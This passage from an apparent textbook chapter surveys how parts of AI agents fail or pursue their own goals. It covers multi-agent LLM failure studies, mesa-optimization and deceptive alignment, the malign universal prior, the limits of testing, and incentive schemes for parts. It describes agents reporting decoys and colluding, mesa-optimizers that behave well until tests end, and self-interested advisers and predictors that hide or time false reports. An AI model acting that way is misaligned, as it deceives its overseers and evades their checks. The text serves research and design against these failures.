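Another safeguard for firms is that badly run ones go bankrupt. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes firms, living things and some AI systems as having two levels of optimization. An outer test, such as profit or survival, measures what matters but gives results slowly. Inner measures, such as a company's count of daily users, are fast enough to guide everyday decisions but may be wrong. If they stay wrong for long enough, the outer test removes whatever relies on them.

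The outer test isn't enough on its own because it provides so little information. Branwen asks the reader to imagine running a business in which the only feedback on billions of decisions is whether it goes bankrupt. The house-builder would have the same trouble if it learned only whether each house sold. If the grand staircase lowered the chance of a sale from 50% to 45%, the house-builder would have to build about 1,500 houses with each type of staircase to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards.

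One of Branwen's examples combines the two levels. Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 software agents to play capture the flag in teams. During matches, the agents learned from internal rewards based on points for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect a lot of points and still lose, for instance by neglecting its teammates. So after each set of matches, a slower process replaced agents that won less often with altered copies of those that won more. This process also adjusted the internal rewards, which became better guides to winning.

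An outer test suits software better than firms, because software that works can be copied exactly, whereas a successful company can't reproduce itself and a failing one may last for decades, as Sears did. The test must also measure the right thing. Population-based training, which the capture-the-flag experiment used, led the predictors in Krueger and colleagues' experiment to make false predictions that helped them later. The agent also learns from a failure only after it has happened, which is too late if a house has collapsed with people inside.

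### Teams of language models

Developers now often build one agent out of several language-model roles. *MS-Eval* (2026) names the coding tools Claude Code, Codex and Cursor among those that support this arrangement. A main agent splits up the task and delegates the pieces to sub-agents, each responsible only for its own piece. Because the roles communicate in words, researchers can read the records to see where things went wrong.

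Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, did this for seven systems, using more than 200 records that averaged over 15,000 lines each. Six experts built up categories from the failures they found, rather than starting from a list of expected ones. Three of them separately labelled 15 records, five at a time, and revised the definitions after discussing their disagreements. Their agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled further records, and its agreement with the experts was 0.77.

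By their count, 42% of the failures came from how the system was specified, 37% from what they call inter-agent misalignment, and 21% from poor checking of the work. Another breakdown in the same paper puts inter-agent misalignment at 31%, so about a third is the safest estimate. The inter-agent category includes six kinds of failure.

| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its reasoning | 14.0% |
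| An agent doesn't ask for clarification | 11.7% |
| The work drifts away from the task | 7.2% |
| The conversation starts over | 2.3% |
| An agent withholds information | 1.7% |
| An agent ignores another's input | 0.2% |

None of these failures requires agents to have conflicting goals, although the word "misalignment" suggests it. The most common one can happen inside a single agent, and excluding it lowers the share to 23%. An agent may withhold information because its goals conflict with another agent's, or because it doesn't realize the other agent needs it.

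The systems ran on GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are far weaker than current models, so the percentages are probably out of date. Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would solve the problem, since groups of very capable people can also fail if badly organized. They tried clearer roles and a different structure on ChatDev, which simulates a software company and had solved only a third of its tasks. The best improvement was 15.6%, and ChatDev was still unreliable.

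Later work has widened the search to include failures that a count of failed tasks misses. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) uses software to derive a separate list of failures for each system from that system's records. *MASIF* (2026) looks for errors in successful runs as well as failed ones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies failures that set off no alarms in a working agent system and that people discovered hours or months later.

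### Which failures are conflicts of goals?

One way to tell whether a part lacks information or has a conflicting goal is to ask what it would do if it had all the information the rest of the agent has. Suppose the stairs part receives the house-builder's value for floor space, 0.8 points per square metre. If it then switches to the ordinary staircase, it only lacked information. If it keeps the grand one because floor space doesn't count towards its score, its goal conflicts with the house-builder's. If two parts have enough information and the same goal but still interfere with each other, they have a coordination problem.

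Many of the reported failures look like lost information. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), a coordinating model assigns a second model to look up economic growth on the World Bank's website. The site doesn't allow automated visits, but the second model doesn't report this, so the coordinator keeps sending the same request. In another case, the second model gives 2016 as a novel's publication date, and the coordinator rejects the answer because it has the date as 2022.

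Lost information can also look like a conflict. An agent that overspends because nobody told it the budget behaves like one that doesn't care about it. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found that limits such as a maximum price or a required approval were often lost or changed when agents delegated tasks.

Coordination failures are common too. In the same study, lead agents routinely submitted their work before the agents they had consulted replied, and this happened more in larger teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting team in which mutual criticism suppressed a correct minority view. In another team, whose agents worked in sequence, the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. Agents that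 edit the same data at the same time can also interfere with one another, but *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) found no cases of this in 600 of the records that Cemri and colleagues released. Most of the systems in those records work by conversation and don't share data in this way.

Shekkizhar and colleagues deliberately created the clearest conflicts of goals. They analysed more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in which each agent worked for a different person or organization. In one security scenario, an agent had private instructions to cover up which computer an attack came from. It reported a decoy even after receiving proof of the real source, so the conflict was real and not just a result of missing information. In simulated markets, some models colluded, but only when their prompts encouraged it. The study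 shows that agents will act on conflicting goals they are given, but it is not evidence that ordinary delegation creates such goals. It also doesn't estimate how often each failure occurs.

Lead agents sometimes stated that a document was "not provided" when another agent had it and they had never asked for it. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that an observer can't distinguish this from deliberate deception without the system's logs. The other agents didn't help, since no agent in any of the runs checked another's factual claim against a source.

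Sometimes the best solution is to divide the task less. *ToMAS* (2026) summarizes research in which simpler systems generally did better than teams with the same budget. A single agent has no other agents to misinform, but it must keep the whole task in its context, and a long enough task will exceed that limit.

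## Optimizers that arise inside a part

Part of an agent can also end up with a goal that nobody gave it. When designers train a neural network to be that part instead of writing it themselves, training keeps whatever does well on the training cases, and the resulting network may do some searching of its own.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the usual terms. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. Good results alone don't make something an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed the cap did the searching. In machine learning, the training process is the base optimizer, and it selects networks by the base objective. If it selects a network that is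 also an optimizer, that network is a mesa-optimizer, and the objective it searches with is its mesa-objective. ("Mesa" comes from the Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta".)

Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever training finds. Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that looks for red things gets the same reward as one that looks for doors. If the doors in a new maze are blue and some other objects are red, the agent that looks for red things will walk past the doors. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not everywhere. This mistake is worse than ordinary incompetence because the agent can still navigate well toward the wrong objects.

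Demski and Garrabrant expect the two objectives to differ usually. A mesa-optimizer that ran the same search as the base optimizer would be pointless, so it has to simplify the problem. They suggest that if the base optimizer wants pizza, the mesa-optimizer may enjoy kneading dough and chopping ingredients.

Writers often illustrate this with evolution, which selected people for leaving offspring but produced people who want other things. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) cites contraception and the taste for sweet food, which once helped people find scarce nutrition and now makes them overweight. Hubinger and colleagues use the same comparison, though they don't expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

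### When training favours a search

Training can tune a network's responses to each situation in advance, or it can produce a network that works out what to do when a situation comes up. Hubinger and colleagues compare the two with a simple model that measures optimization in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining options. Training supplies P bits in total, and there are N situations that each need a completely different response. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of searching for itself, and training spreads the rest evenly over the situations. Each situation then gets

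(P − f(x)) / N + x

and training favours the x that makes this largest.

For example, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With two situations, the best x is 1, so in each situation tuning supplies 49.5 bits of optimization and the network's own search supplies 1. With 20 situations, the best x is 10. Building the search then uses all 100 bits, but each situation gets 10 bits of optimization, compared with 5 from tuning alone. Search does better here because the network can reuse it in every situation, whereas training has to divide its tuning among them. A robot that must clean thousands of different living rooms is more like the case with 20 situations, although Hubinger and colleagues stress that this is a toy model.

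Other features of training probably also affect whether search develops. A preference for short programs favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to write down than every turn of one long maze. Memory also helps, since it gives a search more time to run. A penalty on running time makes search less likely. Gradient descent may also never reach a search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps and half a search algorithm may be useless.

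In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues were confident that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and thought these would arise mainly in more advanced systems. They focused on reinforcement learning, but *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that a mesa-optimizer can arise whenever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that only predicts the next word.

### A world model with its own objective

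A mesa-optimizer, in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, is the trained network itself, not a small agent inside it. The household robot's whole world model could be one.

Suppose the world model locates dirt by searching for an arrangement of crumbs that would explain the camera image. The homes in its training data all had plain rugs, so searching for crumbs to explain every dark patch worked as well as searching for dirt. In a home with a patterned rug, the same search finds crumbs all over the pattern, and the robot vacuums a clean rug.

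A network that linked dark patches to dirt without any internal search would make the same mistake. Search adds more danger when the objective concerns something the network can influence. For example, a world model that searched for forecasts that later images will match could come to favour self-fulfilling forecasts.

A world model may also need to predict people, who make plans. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network that can reason about people's optimization could probably reuse the same machinery to do its own optimization. A robot that predicts only dust seems less likely to develop this ability than one that predicts the family's behavior.

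"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents deceptive alignment as the most worrying case. Here a mesa-optimizer learns enough about its training to score well on purpose, so that training doesn't change its objective. Once training is over, it can behave differently. The network would have to understand its situation and have an objective that extends beyond training, which is far more than a search for dark patches requires.

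### Agents inside a universal prior

Paul Christiano described an extreme version of the problem in 2016. It concerns an ideal predictor that considers every possible program as an explanation of what it observes. This is Solomonoff induction, and its starting weights are the universal prior. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines its prediction for a sequence x as

ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(i) σᵢ(x)

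where σᵢ(x) is the probability that hypothesis i gives to the sequence, and K(i) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies the number i. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight. If the real sequence comes from any computable process, the mixture's predictions eventually become accurate.

Christiano argued that the universal prior may nevertheless be "malign", meaning that some of its hypotheses contain agents who predict well in order to gain influence.

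1. Someone uses the universal prior to make predictions, and bases an important decision on them.
2. The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones, so a short program that simulates an entire universe for billions of years can have a lot of weight.
3. Intelligent beings evolve in some of these universes. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, points to Conway's Game of Life as a simple set of rules with very rich results.
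4. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and realize that someone may be using theirs as a hypothesis.
5. They work out what the predictor is observing and make their universe's output match it, so the hypothesis keeps its weight.
6. Their program, including the instructions for reading its output, is about as short as the honest explanation of the observations, or shorter.
7. When the important decision comes, they change the output.

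The prior's guarantee of accuracy does not rule this out. Suppose the honest hypothesis takes 500 bits and the malign one takes 490. The malign hypothesis starts with 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as much weight and keeps that advantage as long as both predict equally well. If it then makes one false prediction, the mixture gives the true outcome a probability of only 1 in 1,025. The mixture loses about 10 bits of predictive accuracy, but the guarantee allows it to lose up to 500 bits in total compared with the honest hypothesis. The malign hypothesis then loses its weight, but the decision-maker has already acted on the false prediction.

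The argument depends heavily on the sixth premise, because the malign explanation would have almost no effect if it were 10 bits longer than the honest one. Cole Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, quotes a comparison by Wei Dai. The honest program has to specify the real universe's laws and starting conditions, then identify where in that universe the observations come from. The malign program does the same for the other universe, then identifies one of its simulations.

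The malign program can specify the location in fewer bits. A sensor could be anywhere in the universe, whereas the simulators imitate only decision-makers. With invented numbers for illustration, picking one place out of 10²⁴ takes about 80 bits, and picking one simulation out of a million takes about 20. The malign program would then be shorter overall only if describing the simulators' universe takes fewer than 60 extra bits. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Wyeth finds it unclear which program is shorter.

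### Replies to the argument

Wyeth was sceptical at first, but came to think that the universal prior has a blind spot. It gives no special weight to the possibility that it is running on a computer inside the world it predicts, although anything that makes predictions about our universe is inside that universe. He still guesses that the prior is not malign in practice, because the simulators' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes.

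Moments that are simple for them to single out for an intervention also become rare eventually, because fewer than about a million moments can have a description shorter than 20 bits. The predictor should therefore eventually learn that it is not in this kind of simulation. But this could take many years, and a false prediction does the most harm at an important moment.

Another objection is that the inhabitants can't see which part of their universe the program outputs, and never find out whether their efforts worked. Christiano answered that they could try many likely channels with little effort. Only a tiny fraction would be right, but an honest program also needs a very unusual channel to reproduce one particular camera's output. A critic replied that a sensible civilization wouldn't act on such wild guesses, so the program would need extra bits to make the civilization act on them.

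Nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises the problem of computing power. No AI system could use the universal prior, because it is uncomputable, as *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) also points out. Any practical substitute would have to favour fast programs, and a program that simulates whole galaxies to predict one camera is extremely slow. The inhabitants would also have trouble watching the predictor by simulating it, because the predictor is running their universe as one of its hypotheses, so their simulation contains a slower copy of themselves. By the time the simulation reaches the output they want to change, that output is in their past.

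A reply under the post compares a hypothesis to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess whom the government will trust, and exploit this, without building a copy of the government. On this view, a hypothesis only needs to predict more efficiently than the system that contains it. Nostalgebraist answered that leaving out a small detail sometimes changes an idealized result completely, as when engineers ignore the thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing. It remains unclear whether limited computing power is such a detail here.

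David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the problem doesn't depend on the universal prior. He imagines an honest superintelligent oracle that predicts whether humanity's president will later approve of going to war with some aliens or of giving in to them. The oracle reasons that it is probably in a simulation that takes little compute, run by beings who want such oracles to favour the aliens. In that simulation the president will approve of giving in, so the oracle predicts that. Matolcsi thinks the oracle was asked the wrong question, because people should weight a decision's probable results by how much depends on them, and far more depends on the decision if the world is real. He concedes that the whole question is unlikely to have practical consequences any time soon.

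Most of this debate has taken place in blog posts, ten of which appear on the list *Malign Prior Arguments*. One commenter who defends the prior expects the argument that it is malign to fail once someone formalizes it. An older theorem, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), describes a simpler danger. For any computable way of behaving, some universal prior makes AIXI stick to it. If the prior leads the agent to expect disaster from every other action, the agent never tries one and never learns otherwise. This failure requires a badly chosen prior and an agent that acts on it, but no scheming hypotheses.

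### From ideal induction to trained networks

Christiano's argument doesn't apply directly to a trained neural network. Gradient descent adjusts one network of fixed size instead of weighing every possible program, and a network that must produce its output within a second can't first simulate billions of years of another universe. The argument depends on a prior that doesn't penalize long running times. *Agents and Devices* (2018) notes that a related result, that the universal prior contains an interpreter for all agents, is much weaker under a "speed prior", which takes computing time into account.

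The more general worry is that a search for good predictors will find one with goals. A commenter under Wyeth's post defended a version of Solomonoff induction that limits the length and running time of its programs, pointing out that it has the same kind of guarantee on its total error as the unlimited version. Another commenter replied that the time limit would rule out a full simulation of our universe, so the search might settle on a more efficient predictor, possibly one with goals. Such a predictor could stay within the error limit and save its false predictions for when they were most useful to it. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for an explanation of how the guarantee could exclude this.

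The exchange shows that a low total error doesn't prove a predictor harmless, but it gives no reason to think that training commonly finds predictors with goals. For networks, whether it does depends on the conditions Hubinger and colleagues describe.

### Trust from testing

Total error can hide a rare but well-timed failure, and Demski and Garrabrant give a mathematical reason why even long testing can miss it. Suppose a safe program only ever prints 1, and printing a 0 would be a catastrophe. Nobody can understand the code, so the tester can only run the program and watch its output.

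Let W_p be the time before program p prints its first 0, or infinity if it never prints one. Let BB(L) be the largest finite W_p among programs of length L, which is a form of the Busy Beaver function. A tester who sees no 0 from a program of length L by time BB(L) knows that the program is safe. If the tester stops any earlier, the program could still be the one that waits longest.

BB(L) grows faster than any computable function. If some computable function f(L) were always at least as large, a tester could run any program for f(L) steps and know whether it would ever print a 0. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can settle such questions for every program. The standard version of the function gives the maximum number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple idealized computer) with a given number of states can take before it halts. For two, three, four and five states, the values are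 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

Looking at the average instead doesn't help. There are at most 2^L programs of length L, so among those that eventually print a 0, the average delay is at least

BB(L) / 2^L

If a computable function g(L) kept up with this average, then 2^L g(L) would be a computable function that kept up with BB(L), which is impossible. Short programs are still somewhat more trustworthy because they have less room for a hidden exception, but the testing needed grows extremely quickly with length. Demski and Garrabrant add that limiting a program's computational complexity doesn't avoid the problem, since a slightly longer program can wait far longer.

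However, a single program can dominate the average. If 1,023 programs print a 0 on the first step and one prints it only after a billion steps, the average delay is nearly a million steps, yet one step of testing exposes 99.9% of them. So the result rules out any computable testing schedule that gives certainty about every program. It doesn't show that a typical unsafe program goes undetected for long, or that training tends to produce the ones that do.

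A trained network also differs from these programs because it has a fixed size and testers can choose its inputs. The main worry is therefore that it will fail in an untested situation, more than that it will fail after a long delay. If a robot passes 3,000 random tests, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 0.1% of the time in situations like those, but if no test included a patterned rug, they have learned very little about how it behaves in homes that have one. Even realistic tests may not expose a mesa-optimizer that behaves well in order to pass them, because it can wait for signs that the tests are over before it misbehaves.

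The argument also assumes that nobody can understand the program. Demski and Garrabrant say the problem in their example would be easy to solve if people could examine the code. Reading code can't settle every case either, but designers can refuse to use a program they don't understand. For neural networks, this safeguard depends on whether researchers can tell what a network is doing from its internal activity.

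### Looking for a planner inside a network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this for DRC, a network that had learned to play the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards. The player pushes boxes around a grid to get each one onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. "Model-free" means that DRC's designers had not given it a world model or a planner.

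The researchers first trained probes, simple classifiers meant to read a particular concept from the network's internal activity, to look for concepts a planner would need. They then watched how plans formed inside the network. Finally, they altered the plans, and the network's behaviour changed accordingly. This last step matters because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

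The plans emerged during training together with the ability to benefit from extra computing time, as one would expect if the network uses that time to plan. Its planning method strongly resembled a parallel search that works forwards and backwards at once. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) analysed the network's learned filters and explained much of how it represents its future moves and builds a plan from them.

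This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce internal planning that nobody programmed. It also fits Hubinger and colleagues' predictions, since Sokoban has varied puzzles with branching choices, and DRC can carry information from one step to the next. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in future systems, but other researchers introduced DRC in 2019, the same year as their paper. However, the evidence comes from only one type of network on one small game, and Bush and colleagues judged the resemblance to a known search method qualitatively. Hubinger and colleagues' definition also requires an optimizer to score plans against an explicit objective, which a network that builds plans may not do.

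Neither study tests whether the network's objective differs from the one it was trained on. Training rewarded the network for solving puzzles, which it does very well. Bad behaviour in a new situation would not be enough to show that its objective is different. For instance, Africa and Ting's models learned to give themselves high grades, but this could be a habit that training reinforced, without the models searching for ways to get high grades.

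A better test would adapt the red-door example to Sokoban. Researchers could train a network on puzzles in which every target lies next to a wall, then give it puzzles with targets in the open. If it pushed boxes to the walls, they could read its plans to see whether it was searching for a route there or had only learned a habit of pushing that way. They could then block the usual route, because a network that was searching should find another way to the wall.

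## Incentives for parts that have their own goals

A designer who can't tell what a part is aiming for can still treat it as self-interested and set its rewards so that it does best for itself by serving the agent. Economists call this mechanism design. Its proofs assume that the part maximizes its reward, but they don't show that training produces such a part.

### An adviser that hides the better option

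Suppose the household robot can treat a stain with a brush, which works with probability 0.8, or a cloth, which works with probability 0.05. One part, the adviser, reports a chance of success for each tool, and another part, the chooser, picks the tool with the higher reported chance. The robot then scores the adviser by the squared error of its report for the tool used, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

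If the adviser is honest, the chooser takes the brush, and the adviser's expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If the adviser instead reports 0 for the brush and 0.05 for the cloth, the chooser takes the cloth, which lowers the expected loss to 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 but also lowers the chance of a clean rug from 80% to 5%. No observation exposes the lie, because the robot never tries the brush and the forecast for the cloth was accurate. The false report changes which tool the robot picks but, unlike a self-fulfilling prediction, doesn't change how well either tool works.

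An adviser may also lie to be paid for what it knows. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between solar and wind power that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports this honestly, the company picks wind, and the expert earns nothing because it hasn't improved the wind forecast. If it gives its true estimate for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, which the expert believes is the worse investment, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

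Othman and Sandholm first pointed out this problem in 2010. They proved that if the chooser always takes the option with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule guarantees honest forecasts, even if dishonesty about the options not taken doesn't count. A symmetric rule, such as squared error, treats success and failure alike, so the adviser can score as well on an option that is certain to fail as on one that is certain to succeed.

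### Trying every option sometimes

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by having the chooser pick at random, with some chance of taking each option. If it takes option a with probability φ(a), the adviser's loss becomes

(report for a − result)² / φ(a)

Suppose the robot takes the option with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other option 10% of the time. It then scores the first option's forecast nine times as often as the second's, but gives each score for the second nine times as much weight. The adviser's expected loss is the same as if the robot had tried both options every time. That loss is 0.16 + 0.0475 = 0.2075 if the adviser is honest and 0.8 + 0.0475 = 0.8475 if it lies about the brush.

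Chen and colleagues call a decision rule and a scoring rule a strictly proper pair if a forecast's expected score does not depend on how the chooser picks, and only an honest forecast maximizes it. They prove that in every such pair the chooser gives every option a positive probability, whatever the forecasts. Otherwise, two advisers who disagreed only about an option the chooser never takes would expect the same score from any given report. The same report would therefore be best for both, although it could be honest for at most one of them.

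Conversely, any decision rule that gives every option a chance can be part of a strictly proper pair. The designer takes a scoring rule that is strictly proper for ordinary forecasts and divides its score by φ(a). More generally, a pair is strictly proper exactly when every option has a chance and the score has the form

S = G(P) − G′(P) · P + G′(P)ₐω / φ(a)

where P is the table of forecasts, ω is the outcome, G is a strictly convex function and G′ is its slope (or a subgradient, if G has corners). With a single adviser the chooser can sometimes leave an option out, but only for a set of forecasts so sparse that it fills no region of the possible ones.

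To keep the adviser honest, the robot must sometimes use the cloth, which lowers its chance of removing the stain. If it uses the cloth 10% of the time, that chance is 72.5% instead of 80%. If it uses the cloth 1% of the time, the chance is 79.25%, but the robot has to multiply the adviser's score for the cloth forecast by 100. When the robot tries the cloth, an honest forecast then usually brings the adviser a penalty of 0.25, but the penalty is 90.25 if the cloth works, which happens about once in 2,000 decisions. An adviser would learn slowly from such scores. The robot also has to be willing to try any option on its list, including one that the adviser expects to ruin the rug.

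*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids random choice by scoring forecasts of an observable proxy for each option's result. For example, the robot could try both tools on a scrap of the same carpet, but this works only if the scrap resembles the rug. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores a recommendation against an outside result, whether or not anyone follows the advice. This method works only if the advice can't affect that result.

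### Giving the adviser a share in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, keep a chooser that always follows the recommendation, and ask less of the adviser. It recommends one option and predicts the value μ̂ of taking it. If the actual result is worth y, their simplest rule pays

μ̂y − μ̂²/2

When the true expected value is μ, the adviser does best by reporting μ̂ = μ, which earns it μ²/2 on average. That is 0.32 for the brush and 0.00125 for the cloth, so it recommends the brush.

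The payment works like a sale of shares in the result. Each share pays y, and the price rises as the adviser buys more, so it keeps buying until the price reaches what it thinks a share is worth. The number of shares it buys therefore reveals its forecast. For the stain, where y is 0 or 1, the formula equals half of

y − (μ̂ − y)²

In other words, one extra point for the adviser whenever the stain comes out is enough to repair the squared-error score.

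Oesterheld and Conitzer characterize all the rules that work. Leaving aside edge cases and any private evidence that the chooser has, a rule is proper, meaning that the adviser can never do better than by being honest, exactly when

s(μ̂, y) = F(μ̂) + f(μ̂)(y − μ̂)

where F is convex and f, its slope, is never negative. Here f is the number of shares. If it is positive, the adviser strictly prefers to recommend the best option. If it were negative, the adviser would profit from failure, as a trader does who sells a company's shares short. When several advisers could each hold any belief about the options, the same condition applies to each of them.

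Another of their theorems limits what the chooser can learn. Suppose a true and a false prediction for the recommended option have the same expected value, strictly between the worst and best possible values, and the false one doesn't rule out anything that could happen. Every proper rule then gives the adviser the same average reward for either prediction. For example, say a cleaning fluid works perfectly half the time, which is worth 1, and ruins the rug the other half, which is worth 0. The adviser loses nothing by saying that it leaves a faint mark, worth 0.5, 98% of the time, and that the other two results have a 1% chance each. A rule that gave extra reward for the true prediction would again tempt the adviser to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. If the owner minds a ruined rug more than these values suggest, the designer has to change the values.

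Shares also don't guarantee effort, because an adviser may have to use computing time to find anything out, and too small a share won't make this worthwhile. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay experts when the person paying never learns how much effort the information took. They look for the payment scheme that does least badly in the worst case.

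### Auctions for the right to act

Advice is only one of the jobs a part can do. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, build an agent with no central chooser, in which the parts buy and sell the right to act. Each part can carry out one operation. At every step the parts bid, and the highest bidder acts and pays the second-highest bid. This is a Vickrey auction, in which bidding what the item is worth to you is the best strategy whatever the others do. The winner then sells the situation it has produced to the next winner. Its payoff is

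reward now + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step)

where γ discounts the future.

Suppose vacuuming a floor with no toys on it earns a reward of 0.8, and γ is 0.9. The vacuuming part will bid up to 0.8 for a toy-free room. The part that boxes toys earns no reward directly, but it can sell the toy-free room for 0.8, so it can bid 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for the untidy room. Each part needs to consider only its own trade, and the prices carry information about the later reward back to the earlier steps.

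Chang and colleagues define the right bid as the total reward the agent can expect if this part acts now and the best parts act afterwards. If every part bids this amount, the agent behaves optimally. They prove that bidding this way is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no part can gain by changing its own bids while the others keep theirs. If the task has a fixed maximum length, this is also the only equilibrium that remains after repeatedly removing weakly dominated strategies, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

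A winner pays the second-highest bid, but the previous winner receives the highest. A part could therefore bid far too much at no cost to itself and inflate the value of the steps leading up to its turn, creating a market bubble. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues include at least two copies of every part. The two highest bids are then equal at the honest equilibrium, so each winner pays exactly what the previous one receives.

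The theorem doesn't show that the parts will reach this equilibrium, and some equilibria are worse. In Chang and colleagues' example, acting is worth 1 to one part and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The weaker part wins and pays nothing, and the stronger one would have to pay 100 to replace it. Adding copies doesn't eliminate this equilibrium, because if all the others bid 0, none of them gains by outbidding 100. Chang and colleagues argue only that competition from copies makes it harder for parts to learn such bids.

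Their experiments support this on small problems. In a one-step task with options worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, parts with copies learned the most accurate bids. In a chain of six positions with a reward only at the far end, agents whose parts had no copies failed to find the best policy. Even with copies, the part for moving away from the reward outbid the part for moving towards it in a version that still paid the previous winner the highest bid but charged the next one the second-highest. The best version used the second-highest bid for both payments.

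In another test, parts learned to combine rotations and shifts so that a fixed classifier could recognize distorted digits, and earned an average of 0.933 out of 1. In a two-room maze, the auction adapted faster than a single network when the researchers moved the reward to a different goal.

These auctions divide up whatever reward the agent receives. If the robot's evaluator still scores toys under the sofa above toys in the box, a part that pushes them under the sofa can outbid the part that boxes them, even when every part bids honestly.

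### Hypotheses that bid

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses an auction to define what it means for an agent with limited computing power to choose well. Suppose one option pays the value of a very distant binary digit of π, and another pays 0.6 for certain. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, which it can't do. A sensible agent would learn that such digits average 0.5 and take the 0.6.

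In this construction, the bidders are hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis can't bid more than its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Suppose one hypothesis recommends the cloth and promises 0.9, another recommends the brush and promises 0.8, and each has a wealth of 5. The cloth hypothesis wins at first but loses about 0.85 each time. After about five wins, it has too little wealth left to outbid the other. The agent also gives every hypothesis a small allowance, so that one with bad luck can eventually bid again. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the average paid out per decision shrinks to zero.

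The resulting agent's estimates do not, on average, exceed its actual rewards in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent keeps testing it, and the hypothesis's record on those tests (its rewards minus its promises) falls without limit at the times when the agent rejects it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such an agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. They also prove that if, for each decision, the agent can efficiently identify an option with a known minimum reward, its average reward will in the long run be at least the average of those minimums.

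These guarantees cover averages over an endless series of decisions and ignore how one decision affects later ones. A hypothesis can promise less than it delivers for years, build up wealth, and then spend it on a false promise when the stakes are highest, and the agent's long-run average would hardly change. The malign hypotheses in Christiano's argument exploit the same kind of weakness. Testing a hypothesis can also do damage, because the agent has to follow the hypothesis's recommendation during the test.

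### Pooling what the parts want

Auctions let one part decide at a time. A designer could instead combine the parts' preferences and act on the result. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when every part gains from this. They represent part i by a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, and treat the outcomes to which it gives a high probability as the ones it favours. The combined agent uses a weighted logarithmic pool:

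P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The weights β add up to 1, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many neural networks already combine components this way, because adding their scores before softmax, the usual final step, amounts to multiplying probabilities.

An outcome o is worth log Pᵢ(o) to part i. The part gains from joining if this is higher on average when outcomes follow the pool than when they follow its own distribution:

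Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes and two parts that differ, no positive weights let one part gain without the other losing. Suppose the toys can go in a box or on a shelf, and the parts give the box 60% and 90%. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 79%. This is better for the part that gave it 60%, since that part also prefers the box, but worse for the other.

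With three or more outcomes, all the parts can gain. Suppose the toys could also go in a basket.

| | Box | Shelf | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Another part | 90% | 2% | 8% |
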